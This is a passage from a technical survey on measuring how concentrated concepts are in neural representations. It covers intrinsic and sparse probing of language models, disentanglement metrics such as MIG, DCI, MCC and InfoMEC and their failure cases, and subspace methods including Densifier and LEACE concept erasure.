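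Apart from sampling error, the average can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a poor probe can only underestimate the information. In the rotated code, u gives ½ bit about a, but a Gaussian doesn't fit its two possible values exactly, so the estimate is 0.49. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues divide the estimate by H(v), so that 1 means complete information. For each set, they report the best estimate from any smaller set inside it, because an extra dimension can't remove information. Their curves therefore never fall, even where the probe gets worse.

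They prefer this measure to accuracy because accuracy can be high even when the probe has learned nothing. In Latin, the probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value was right 65% of the time, and the estimated information was close to zero.

### Results for 36 languages

The study compared word representations from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and multilingual BERT, whose vectors also depend on the rest of the sentence. The labels for attributes such as tense, number, gender and case came from grammatically annotated texts in 36 languages.

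On average, the best two fastText dimensions gave a normalised mutual information of 0.306, about twice as much as the best two BERT dimensions. At 50 dimensions, the gap shrank to 0.053. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate that encoding an attribute takes roughly 10 dimensions in fastText and 35 in BERT. BERT's last layer therefore holds nearly as much of this information as fastText but spreads it more widely. There were exceptions: in the Indic languages, BERT was already ahead at two dimensions, and with 50 dimensions it encoded animacy, gender and number better than fastText did. Using the full vector instead of the best 50 dimensions added little or no accuracy.

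These figures depend on how well a Gaussian fits. The researchers report that their search missed a pair of fastText dimensions that clearly carry information about grammatical number in Portuguese but don't have a Gaussian distribution. If a Gaussian fits one kind of representation worse than the other, the information in that kind will look more spread out than it is.

### Training one probe on many subsets

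Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022). They treat the choice of dimensions as a latent (unobserved) variable and train a single linear probe to work for many choices. At each step, the procedure draws a few random subsets of dimensions, sets the dimensions outside each subset to zero, and adjusts the probe to predict from what is left. It also learns which dimensions to draw more often. One version includes each dimension independently, with its own probability. The other first picks the subset's size at random, so the probe is trained more often on small subsets.

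The researchers compared probes by drawing random sets of BERT dimensions and estimating the normalised mutual information for up to 29 combinations of language and attribute. Retraining a probe for every set gives the best estimates but takes hours instead of minutes, so they did this for only six combinations.

| Probe | Combinations | 10 dimensions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 29 | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −413.80 |
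| Linear, trained on all dimensions at once | 29 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.59 |
| Latent-variable, size picked first | 29 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Latent-variable, size picked first | 6 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Retrained for every set | 6 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Although true mutual information can't be negative, the estimate can be, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, suppose a probe for a yes/no concept is certain and right nine times out of ten, but the tenth time gives the true answer a probability of one in a thousand. Its accuracy is 90%, but its estimated information is almost exactly zero. The Gaussian probe had this kind of problem. Its accuracy tended to be higher than the latent-variable probes', even where its information estimates were far below zero.

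A few very bad cases pull down the Gaussian probe's averages. With 50 random dimensions, it still gave the higher estimate in 42% of comparisons, and it did slightly better than the latent-variable probe when each was used to select a few of the best dimensions. Its failures with large sets therefore don't invalidate the 2020 results for small sets.

The last row of the table is a baseline in which fifty dimensions drawn at random contained 0.36 of the information about an attribute, compared with 0.81 for all 768. A small set of dimensions that predicts a concept is evidence of concentration only to the extent that it does better than random sets of the same size.

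The curves also differed between languages. Predicting gender took more dimensions in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. The 30 dimensions most informative about number overlapped more than expected by chance across five languages, including Arabic and English.

### Sparse probes, layers and model size

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each word position separately. Its k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. One method for selecting neurons starts with a probe that uses many of them and repeatedly drops those with the smallest weights, retraining each time. For small k, another method can find a provably best set among the neurons that pass a first filter. The researchers tested more than 100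 concepts on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In the early layers, concepts tended to be spread over several polysemantic neurons. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to compounds such as "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. Many single neurons separated the test examples almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data, because each neuron responded to a different set of other phrases.

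In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that respond to the broader context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Switching off one French neuron in the smallest model raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000, the increase was only 0.2%. The researchers say it is extremely difficult to prove that even these neurons represent only one concept, because a rare second one could go unnoticed.

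On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per concept, but the trend varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated with size, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some simple properties of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models. This may be because a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, while a small model has a single neuron for capital letters. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons in the large model, even though each one is more specific.

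This example shows why a slowly rising curve isn't proof of superposition. A model might represent athletes with one neuron for each sport, or "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for living, female and soccer. In both cases, a probe needs several neurons even though each represents a single concept. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), an earlier study of BERT-era models, found similar variety among word classes, with information about verbs distributed across many neurons and interjections needing only a few.

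### Recent language models

Sparse probing has since become a standard test for sparse autoencoders and related methods. For example, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the best one or five latents to check whether a new method keeps information concentrated, in both image and language models. Many such tests use the 113 yes/no tasks that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). These include recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. On Gemma-2-9B, they ranked latents by the difference between their average activations for "yes" and "no" examples and trained a probe on the top k. Larger values of k gave better results. Adding these probes to a set of ordinary ones that could use the whole representation lowered performance slightly. The top few latents therefore held much of the relevant information, but not all.

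Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used sentences labelled for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. The performance of their sparse probes generally levelled off at about 10 latents, although most latents responded to only one of the four concepts. As in the example of the athletes, a concept can be spread over several dimensions even when each dimension is specific.

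In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the 113 tasks on neurons and on transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a longer, sparser code. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons | 1 transcoder latent | 16 transcoder latents |
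|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.843 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.849 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 | 0.829 | 0.900 |

A single well-chosen neuron thus achieves most of the attainable performance, and does better than a single latent from a code that researchers trained to be more interpretable. The scores are somewhat inflated because, for each task, they come from the layer that did best on the test examples.

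The same study shows that neurons can separate a phrase from chosen alternatives without being specific to it. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. One neuron gave an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and eight neurons gave 0.98 to 0.99. For each phrase, they then found the passage of ordinary text that most strongly activated the best neuron. That passage contained the phrase in 0.0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the best transcoder latents. In the newer Gemma 4 26B, which divides its neurons into many small groups and uses only a few groups for each word, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

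### Other axes and other sets

All these methods count dimensions, so their results depend on the choice of axes. If a concept lies along one axis of a 768-dimensional space, then after a random rotation its direction typically has a weight of only 1/√768, or about 0.04, on each new axis. This flattens the curve, so a slow rise may mean only that the concept's direction doesn't line up with an axis.

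Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 neuron activations and then mixes them into 4,096 outputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons or outputs that lets the model choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", with the rest fixed at their average values. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of outputs. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough for almost normal performance. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because they have a privileged basis and the outputs don't.

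More than one small set of dimensions may also be sufficient. In the redundant code (a, a, b), a search for a stops after finding one copy and misses the other. Gurnee and colleagues point out that sparse probes can miss important neurons in this way, and that finding them all requires removing the chosen neurons and searching again. Ranking dimensions by average difference would instead select both copies, although the second adds no information. It also favours dimensions with large values, since multiplying a dimension by ten multiplies the difference by ten without adding information. A search that uses this ranking may therefore need more dimensions than necessary.

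### Good probes, good rankings and information in use

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argue that studies often confuse the quality of a probe with the quality of its ranking of dimensions. They compared three ways to rank the dimensions of multilingual BERT: by the weights of a linear probe, by greedy search with the Gaussian probe, and by the difference between average activations. They tried the linear and Gaussian probes with every ranking, including random and reversed ones.

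In almost half of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, top-ranked dimensions beat random ones and random ones beat bottom-ranked ones, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of dimensions. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked dimensions than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked ones. Elsewhere the Gaussian probe did so badly with its top-ranked dimensions that the linear probe beat it with random or even bottom-ranked ones. For small sets, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, which suggests that the Gaussian search finds good small sets.

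Some of the Gaussian probe's accuracy came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by giving each word a random label and measuring how well the probes learned them. The Gaussian probe had a smaller gap between its accuracy on the real attribute and on the random labels than the linear probe did. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, where a small set of words, such as pronouns, makes up much of the data.

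Even a reliable probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Antverg and Belinkov changed the selected dimensions and observed which words BERT predicted. Setting dimensions to zero had little effect. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 without causing more errors. Shifting dimensions towards their average for another value of the attribute had a larger effect. For gender in Spanish, shifting 50 dimensions in layer 2 changed only the gender of the predicted word in 37% of cases, and 49% of all predictions were wrong. Setting the same 50 dimensions to zero caused errors in 1% of cases, none of them in gender alone.

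The ranking by average difference usually produced the most changes of the intended kind. For number in Spanish, it changed 25% to 40% of predictions, depending on the layer, compared with 16% to 20% for the Gaussian ranking. The comparison somewhat favors the average-difference ranking, because each dimension is shifted in proportion to that same difference, so the top-ranked dimensions also move furthest. But the linear ranking also beat the Gaussian one in most cases, even though the Gaussian search had found better small sets for prediction.

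## Scoring a representation against known factors

A search for the best dimensions deals with one concept at a time. To grade a whole representation, researchers usually use artificial data, such as computer-drawn shapes, because they know every factor that generated it. They can then make a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor, where each entry measures how much information the dimension carries about the factor. A dimension carries only one factor if its row has a single large entry, and a factor sits in only one dimension if its column does.

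Researchers call "one factor per dimension" disentanglement or modularity, and "one dimension per factor" completeness or compactness. A representation can have either property without the other. For factors a and b, the code (a, a, b) is modular but not compact because it stores a twice, and the single number 2a + b is compact but not modular because it mixes both factors.

### The mutual information gap

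Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures whether there is one dimension per factor. For each factor fₖ, it takes the dimension with the most mutual information about the factor and subtracts the information in the runner-up:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best dimension; fₖ) − I(runner-up; fₖ)] / H(fₖ)

K is the number of factors. Dividing by the factor's entropy keeps each term between 0 and 1.

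In the plain code (a, b), each factor has one dimension that carries 1 bit about it and another that carries none, so MIG is 1. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, both dimensions carry ½ bit about each factor, so both gaps and the MIG are 0. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value because the highest alone would still give the rotated code a score of ½. The subtraction also penalises duplicate dimensions, so (a, a, b) has a gap of 0 for a and 1 for b, and its MIG is ½.

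A gap of zero can therefore mean that a factor is evenly spread, stored twice or missing. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) points out that when a model's latents carry almost no information, its MIG approaches zero however the latents are arranged.

MIG can also be too high. Suppose a code consists of 2a + b and a second dimension of pure noise. The gap is a full bit for each factor, so MIG is 1, although one number holds both factors. This happened in practice in *FAVAE* (2019), where a model trained on simple data gathered all the factors into one latent and its MIG became large. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, proposed a stricter version, for which lower is better:

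JEMMIG(fₖ) = H(best dimension, fₖ) − I(best dimension; fₖ) + I(runner-up; fₖ)

The first term is the joint entropy, which is the uncertainty about the dimension and the factor taken together. The result for a is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the plain code and 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 in the code with 2a + b, where the extra bit is the information about b.

Do and Tran also warn that dividing by entropy favours unbalanced factors. A yes/no factor that is true 1% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a gap of 0.08 bits gives the maximum score.

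The result also depends on how researchers estimate mutual information. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues computed it from 10,000 inputs after sorting each dimension's values into 20 bins. Different bins can change the estimate considerably.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, score disentanglement and completeness separately and add a third score, informativeness, for how much information the representation holds about the factors. Researchers call the three scores DCI. The method starts with a probe that predicts each factor from all the dimensions at once. The entry Rᵢⱼ in the grid is the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j. If the probe is a lasso, a linear regression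 that pushes unneeded weights to zero, the importance is the size of the weight. If it is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the importance depends on how often the trees split the data on that dimension.

To score dimension i for disentanglement, Eastwood and Williams turn its row into shares that add up to 1 and compute their entropy:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ) / log K

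Dᵢ is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall score D averages the Dᵢ, weighting each dimension by its share of total importance, so unused dimensions don't count.

Completeness applies the same formula to the columns. If Qⱼ is the list of shares that the L dimensions have in predicting factor j, then

Cⱼ = 1 − H(Qⱼ) / log L

and C is the average over factors. Suppose there are four dimensions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 1.36 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even spread, so completeness is 1 − 1.36/2, or about 0.32. An even spread gives 0, and a single dimension gives 1.

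Completeness also depends on the length of the code. A factor split equally between two dimensions scores 0 in a code with two dimensions, 0.5 with four and 0.9 with 1,024, even if the other dimensions are unused. Scores are therefore hard to compare between codes of different lengths.

Informativeness was originally the probe's prediction error, though later work subtracts the error from 1 so that higher is better.

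All three numbers depend on the probe. Eastwood and Williams trained several models, each with 10 latents, on images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and in the amounts of red, green and blue. A variational autoencoder had a disentanglement score of 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with the random forest. Its variant β-VAE scored 0.66 and 0.90, so which model scored higher depended on the probe.

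Some factors also don't fit into one dimension. The teapot's horizontal angle is circular, and several latents resembled its sine or cosine. Storing an angle this way lowers a model's completeness score, even though a single number can't represent the full circle without a jump.

### Explicitness and size

A code can mix its factors thoroughly and still be easy to use, because a linear probe can undo a rotation. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, therefore added a score for explicitness, or ease of use. They train a series of probes from weak to powerful and plot the error against the probe's capacity, such as the depth of its decision trees. If the curve starts low and stays flat, even a weak probe can read the factor. The score is

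E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_guess − ℓ_best)]

Here A is the area between the curve and the lowest error that any probe reaches with this code. The two κ terms are the largest and smallest capacities, ℓ_guess is the error of a baseline guess, and ℓ_best is the lowest error possible in principle.

Suppose probes with capacities 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and guessing has an error of 1. The area A is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and the denominator is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, so E is 0.5. If the weakest probe had no error, A would be 0 and E would be 1.

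The other addition is size, S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions. Longer codes tend to be easier to read, but they score lower on size. On about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven factors, an autoencoder with 5 dimensions had an explicitness of 0.74 and a size score of 1.4, while one with 500 dimensions had an explicitness of 0.93 and a size score of 0.01.

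Eastwood and colleagues also scored the true factors after mixing them evenly. In theory, such a code has D = C = 0 and I = E = 1. With neural-network probes on the robot data, they measured D = 0.13, C = 0.22 and I = E = 1.0.

They then tested 30 representations on new tasks with simple probes. When the probes were linear, explicitness correlated with performance at 0.96, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. The comparison somewhat favours explicitness, because the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors or whether a factor was above its median, and both are easier when the factors are easy to read from the representation.

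### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the most common score in research on recovering the hidden variables that generated a dataset. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers from two branches of this research and found that 25 relied on MCC and only 2 on DCI.

MCC pairs each factor with a different dimension and picks the pairing with the highest average correlation, ignoring signs:

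MCC = max over pairings π of (1/K) Σⱼ |corr(fⱼ, z_π(j))|

Here z_π(j) is the dimension paired with factor j. As *ICE-BeeM* (2020) explains, the pairing is necessary because the order of the dimensions is arbitrary. Without it, the code (b, a) would score 0.

MCC combines both properties because it requires a separate dimension for each factor, but it can stay fairly high when dimensions mix factors. In the rotated code, each dimension has a correlation of 1/√2 with each factor, so MCC is 0.71. Correlation also measures only linear relationships. If a factor is normally distributed and a dimension stores its cube, the correlation is 0.77 even though no information is lost. A variant based on Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of values, gives 1.

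Many papers also report R², the share of each factor's variance that a probe can explain from all the dimensions together. With a linear probe, R² is 1 for the rotated code, so it shows whether the information is easy to extract but not whether it is concentrated.

The table shows these scores for the small codes from earlier, where r is a coin toss. D and C assume a probe that can read everything in the code and assigns equal importance to equally useful dimensions. R² assumes a linear probe.

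| Code | MIG | D | C | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (u, v), the rotated code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (a, a, b) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| (2a + b, noise) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| (r, a·r, b) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the plain code gets the maximum score on every metric. In the last row, D is 1 because both halves of the encrypted pair are useful only for predicting a, while MIG and MCC detect nothing about a because they are computed one dimension at a time. The scores in the third row depend on how the probe treats duplicates. A lasso might use only one copy of a, which would raise C to 1.

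### InfoMEC

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), Hsu and colleagues introduced InfoMEC, a set of scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness. It fills the grid with mutual information divided by the factor's entropy, as MIG does, but scores the rows as well as the columns. For each dimension, it divides the largest entry in the row by the sum of the row. Modularity is the average of these ratios, rescaled so that an even spread gives 0:

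InfoM = (average ratio − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Compactness (InfoC) is calculated the same way from the columns, with L in place of K. Explicitness (InfoE) is the share of the uncertainty about a factor that a linear probe removes, averaged over the factors. The rotated code scores 0 on modularity and compactness and 1 on explicitness.

Hsu and colleagues prefer a ratio to a gap because a gap ignores all but the two largest entries. The next table applies the three formulas to the same shares of information across four dimensions.

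| Shares | Gap, as in MIG | Ratio, as in InfoC | Entropy, as in DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows tie under the ratio, but the gap and the entropy rank them in opposite orders. The gap depends most on how small the second-largest value is, and the entropy depends most on how few dimensions carry the information.

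If a code has more active dimensions than factors, either some factor has more than one dimension or some dimension mixes factors, so the code can't be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact. Hsu and colleagues prioritize modularity. When they ranked trained models with both InfoMEC and DCI, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 for modularity but only 0.59 for compactness.

### Early counterexamples

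*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) requires a score to be high for every code that has the property being measured and low for every code that lacks it. The paper shows that DCI's disentanglement score fails both requirements.

In one of their examples, with 11 factors, each dimension has 80% of its importance for its own factor and 2% for each of the other ten. D is only 0.6, because the ten small shares together add a lot of entropy. In another example, with two factors, the first dimension captures the first factor perfectly. The second dimension is almost useless, with an importance of 0.09 for the second factor and 0.01 for the first. D is still 0.957, because the weak dimension has little weight in the average.

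MIG passes both tests, but only as a measure of whether each factor is encoded in a single dimension. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that any one-dimensional code has this property, no matter how many factors it mixes.

Another proposed score looks for one clean dimension per factor and ignores the rest. For the code (a, 2a + b, b), where a and b are the factors, this score is 1 because the first and last dimensions are clean. MIG is 0 because the middle dimension also determines both factors, and D is 0.5 if importance is measured by mutual information. Like other duplicates, the middle dimension matters only to someone who wants to remove a factor.

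These are extreme cases that trained models may not produce often. On two artificial image datasets, Sepliarskaia and colleagues found that the scores ranked models in broadly similar orders.

### Correlated factors

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores more systematically. They generated factors and computed codes from them with formulas rather than trained networks, so they knew whether each code was entangled. Most tests used 5 factors and 1,000 samples.

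In real data, factors are often correlated, as height and weight are. Joshi and colleagues show what this does to MCC with two factors of equal variance and a correlation of ρ. The code stores f₁ + εf₂ and εf₁ + f₂, where ε, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of mixing. The correlation between each factor and its own dimension is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 for factors with a correlation of 0.9. The code is the same in both cases, but MCC rises because a mixture of two strongly correlated factors also correlates strongly with each of them. In the tests, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled codes.

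The rotated code is an exception because its second dimension stores only the difference between the factors, which shrinks as they become more alike. Its MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 when the factors have a correlation of 0.9.

With 10 factors, D fell almost to zero for even moderately entangled codes, which makes them hard to distinguish from codes that contain no information. MIG dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99, even though the code stored one factor per dimension and so wasn't entangled at all. When factors share information, a dimension that stores one of them also carries information about the others. This narrows the gap that MIG measures between the two dimensions most informative about each factor.

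### Noise and small samples

A code of random numbers should score zero, but Joshi and colleagues found that MCC gave pure noise a score of 0.83 when there were half as many dimensions as samples. In a small sample, some dimensions correlate with a factor by chance, and MCC searches for the best matches. For m dimensions and n samples, they estimate that noise scores at least roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

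For the case with 10 dimensions and 20 samples, which scored 0.83, they calculate a value of 0.48 from the formula. They attribute the difference to the formula's inaccuracy in very small samples.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable once the number of dimensions exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. But by their own formula, the estimate doesn't depend on that ratio alone. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 samples, the ratio is again one half, but the estimate is only about 0.05. With 4,096 dimensions and 400 samples, which is more typical of studies of language models, it is about 0.20, which is high enough to distort a comparison but far below 0.83.

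R² for noise stayed close to zero throughout, because researchers compute it on samples not used to train the probe. D rose moderately when samples were scarce.

### More dimensions than factors

Modern representations usually have far more dimensions than labelled factors. Joshi and colleagues mixed 5 factors into codes of increasing length, making each dimension a different weighted sum of the factors. D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with 10, even though every code was entangled. This is probably because, among 50 random mixtures, a few happen to lie close to a single factor, so the probe relies on those and D gives the others little weight.

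Eastwood and colleagues had found something similar with real data. With random forests as probes, the raw pixels of the robot photographs scored 0.84 for disentanglement, compared with 0.39 for β-VAE, a model designed to separate factors. With neural-network probes, the pixels scored 0.22.

MCC had the opposite problem when Joshi and colleagues stored each factor in a separate group of dimensions, such as its sine and cosine, from which a probe could recover it completely. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to 0.65 with ten, while D stayed near 1. They count this as a failure of MCC, but the lower score is correct for someone who wants each factor in a single dimension, because the information is more spread out.

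### Missing factors

A code can lose most of the factors and still get a perfect score. If it keeps only some factors, each in its own dimension, MCC averages over the pairs it can form and is 1 even if only one factor is left. Joshi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data D also approaches 1, because the lost factors have no importance in any row. According to their overview, D indicates perfect disentanglement even when nine of ten factors are lost.

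Their results aren't entirely consistent, since they also describe a test in which D declines steadily as factors disappear. The way the importances are scaled may explain this. Suppose a code has one dimension and keeps one of ten factors. If the lost factors have zero importance, D is 1. If the importances instead add up to 1 for every factor, as Eastwood and colleagues define them, the single dimension appears equally important for all ten, and D is 0.

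Informativeness and R² do reveal the loss. If the factors are independent, R² is roughly the share of factors that the code keeps. But these scores can also be low for a code that has lost nothing. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so temperature and current determine the other two. None of the scores they tested accounted for the redundancy of a factor that depends on two others jointly, as voltage does here.

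### Choosing a score

Joshi and colleagues recommend collecting many more samples than there are dimensions and always reporting what a random code of the same size would score. If the factors are independent and there are as many dimensions as factors, they consider MCC, D and R² reliable. If there are more dimensions than factors, they advise using several scores and comparing the results with those of codes of matched size. They haven't tested factors that take only a few values, such as shape or grammatical tense, or codes that trained networks produce.

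Researchers still use the older scores. In September 2026, *GDLAM* reported MIG and DCI for a model of robot actions, and in October *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* reported MCC. Some tests of sparse autoencoders also use MCC, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R². It is a good check of whether the information is present, but it can't replace the other scores as a measure of concentration, because the rotated code has an R² of 1. Researchers who need MCC for correlated factors could also score a deliberate mixture of those factors. If a trained code scores no higher than the mixture, its score is not evidence that it separates the factors.

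## Finding a subspace that holds one concept

A representation can score badly on these measures merely because its concepts lie along directions between the axes. In the rotated code, for example, (u+v)/√2 equals a, so the information about a is fully concentrated in one direction, but a search over individual dimensions doesn't test that direction.

A linear projection can gather information about a concept into a small subspace. It keeps only the representation's coordinates along a few chosen directions. Finding these directions usually requires labelled examples of the concept, and different methods choose different directions.

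### Ultradense word embeddings

Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016) described an early method called Densifier in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*. It learns an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the space of word embeddings and may also mirror it. This preserves distances and loses no information. After the transformation, one dimension or a small block of dimensions should hold a property such as sentiment, and the other dimensions should hold everything else.

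Training uses a list of words that people have labelled as, say, positive or negative. If e_v is the embedding of word v, and q is the row of Q that produces the chosen dimension, the method maximises

α Σ |q·(e_v − e_w)| − (1 − α) Σ |q·(e_v − e_w)|

The first sum covers pairs of words with different labels, the second covers pairs with the same label, and α sets the balance between them. In the rotated code, the distance along u averages √2 for both kinds of pair, so u does not separate the two values of a. Along (u+v)/√2, the average is 2 for pairs with different labels and 0 for pairs with the same label, so this direction scores higher. Each training step makes Q slightly non-orthogonal, so the researchers then replace it with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

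A single dimension was enough to rank words by sentiment. In a public competition on Twitter vocabulary, it reached a rank correlation of 0.654 with human scores, compared with 0.626 for the winning entry. About 300 labelled words were enough for training. When the researchers instead kept some of the original dimensions, performance began to fall when they kept fewer than 200. Embeddings trained from scratch with only 60 dimensions also did worse, reaching a correlation of 0.568, compared with 0.661 for one dimension extracted from 400.

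Rothe and colleagues also used the shortened embeddings to classify English tweets and Czech film reviews by sentiment.

| Dimensions | English accuracy | Czech accuracy | English examples per second in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 66.6% | 80.3% | 4 |
| 40 | 66.2% | 80.3% | 85 |
| 4 | 64.6% | 77.1% | 178 |

The classifiers also received scores from sentiment lexicons, so they didn't depend on the embeddings alone. The method failed for word frequency, where the correlation was only 0.36 for English. Rothe and colleagues suggest that the embeddings contain little information about frequency, since rare words can appear in the same contexts as common ones.

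In *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, Dufter and Schütze (2019) squared the distances in the formula, which turns the search into a standard matrix problem with an exact solution. The average correlation hardly changed (0.581 instead of 0.580), but training became more stable. An ordinary linear classifier did better than both methods, at 0.618.

Rothe and colleagues hoped to divide a whole embedding into a dozen or so meaningful subspaces. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) attempted something similar without labels. They rotated the space and divided it into blocks so that, within each block, every point had a close neighbour. They then changed one piece of information in GPT-2's input and measured how concentrated the effects were, from 0 (spread evenly over the blocks) to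 1 (all in one block). The learned blocks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for blocks of the original dimensions.

### Four measures of a subspace

A probe can read sentiment from a subspace even if that subspace holds only some of the information about sentiment, or also holds other information. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) therefore use four measures in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. For each measure, they train a linear probe on either the subspace or its complement, which is what remains of the representation after projecting out the subspace.

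- Retention is the accuracy of predicting the concept from the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy of predicting the concept from the complement.
- Purity is the error rate of predicting a second concept from the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate of predicting the second concept from the complement.

High retention and low leakage mean that the subspace contains the concept, while high purity and low interference mean that it is disentangled from the second concept. At best, retention equals the accuracy of a probe on the whole representation, and leakage equals the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Unlike causal tests such as RAVEL, these measures don't require a model that generates text.

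The next table applies them to two of the small codes, with a as the concept and b as the second concept.

| Code | Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, v) | u | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| (u, v) | (u+v)/√2 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| (a, a, b) | first dimension | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| (a, a, b) | sum of the first two | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

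In the duplicated code, only removing the sum leaves no trace of a.

### Reading a concept and erasing it

Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways to estimate a subspace. Two come from classifiers. Logistic regression is an ordinary linear probe, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions that separate the classes widely relative to the spread within each class. Two others use the average representation of each class. One takes the subspace these averages span, and the other uses the covariance between the representation and the labels, which gives nearly the same directions.

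The fifth, *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept from a representation while changing as little else as possible. The paper proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output for the class average. Because the usual loss functions are convex, replacing every example with its class average never raises the probe's average loss. If the class averages are identical, the probe then gives the same output for every example, which is a constant guess.

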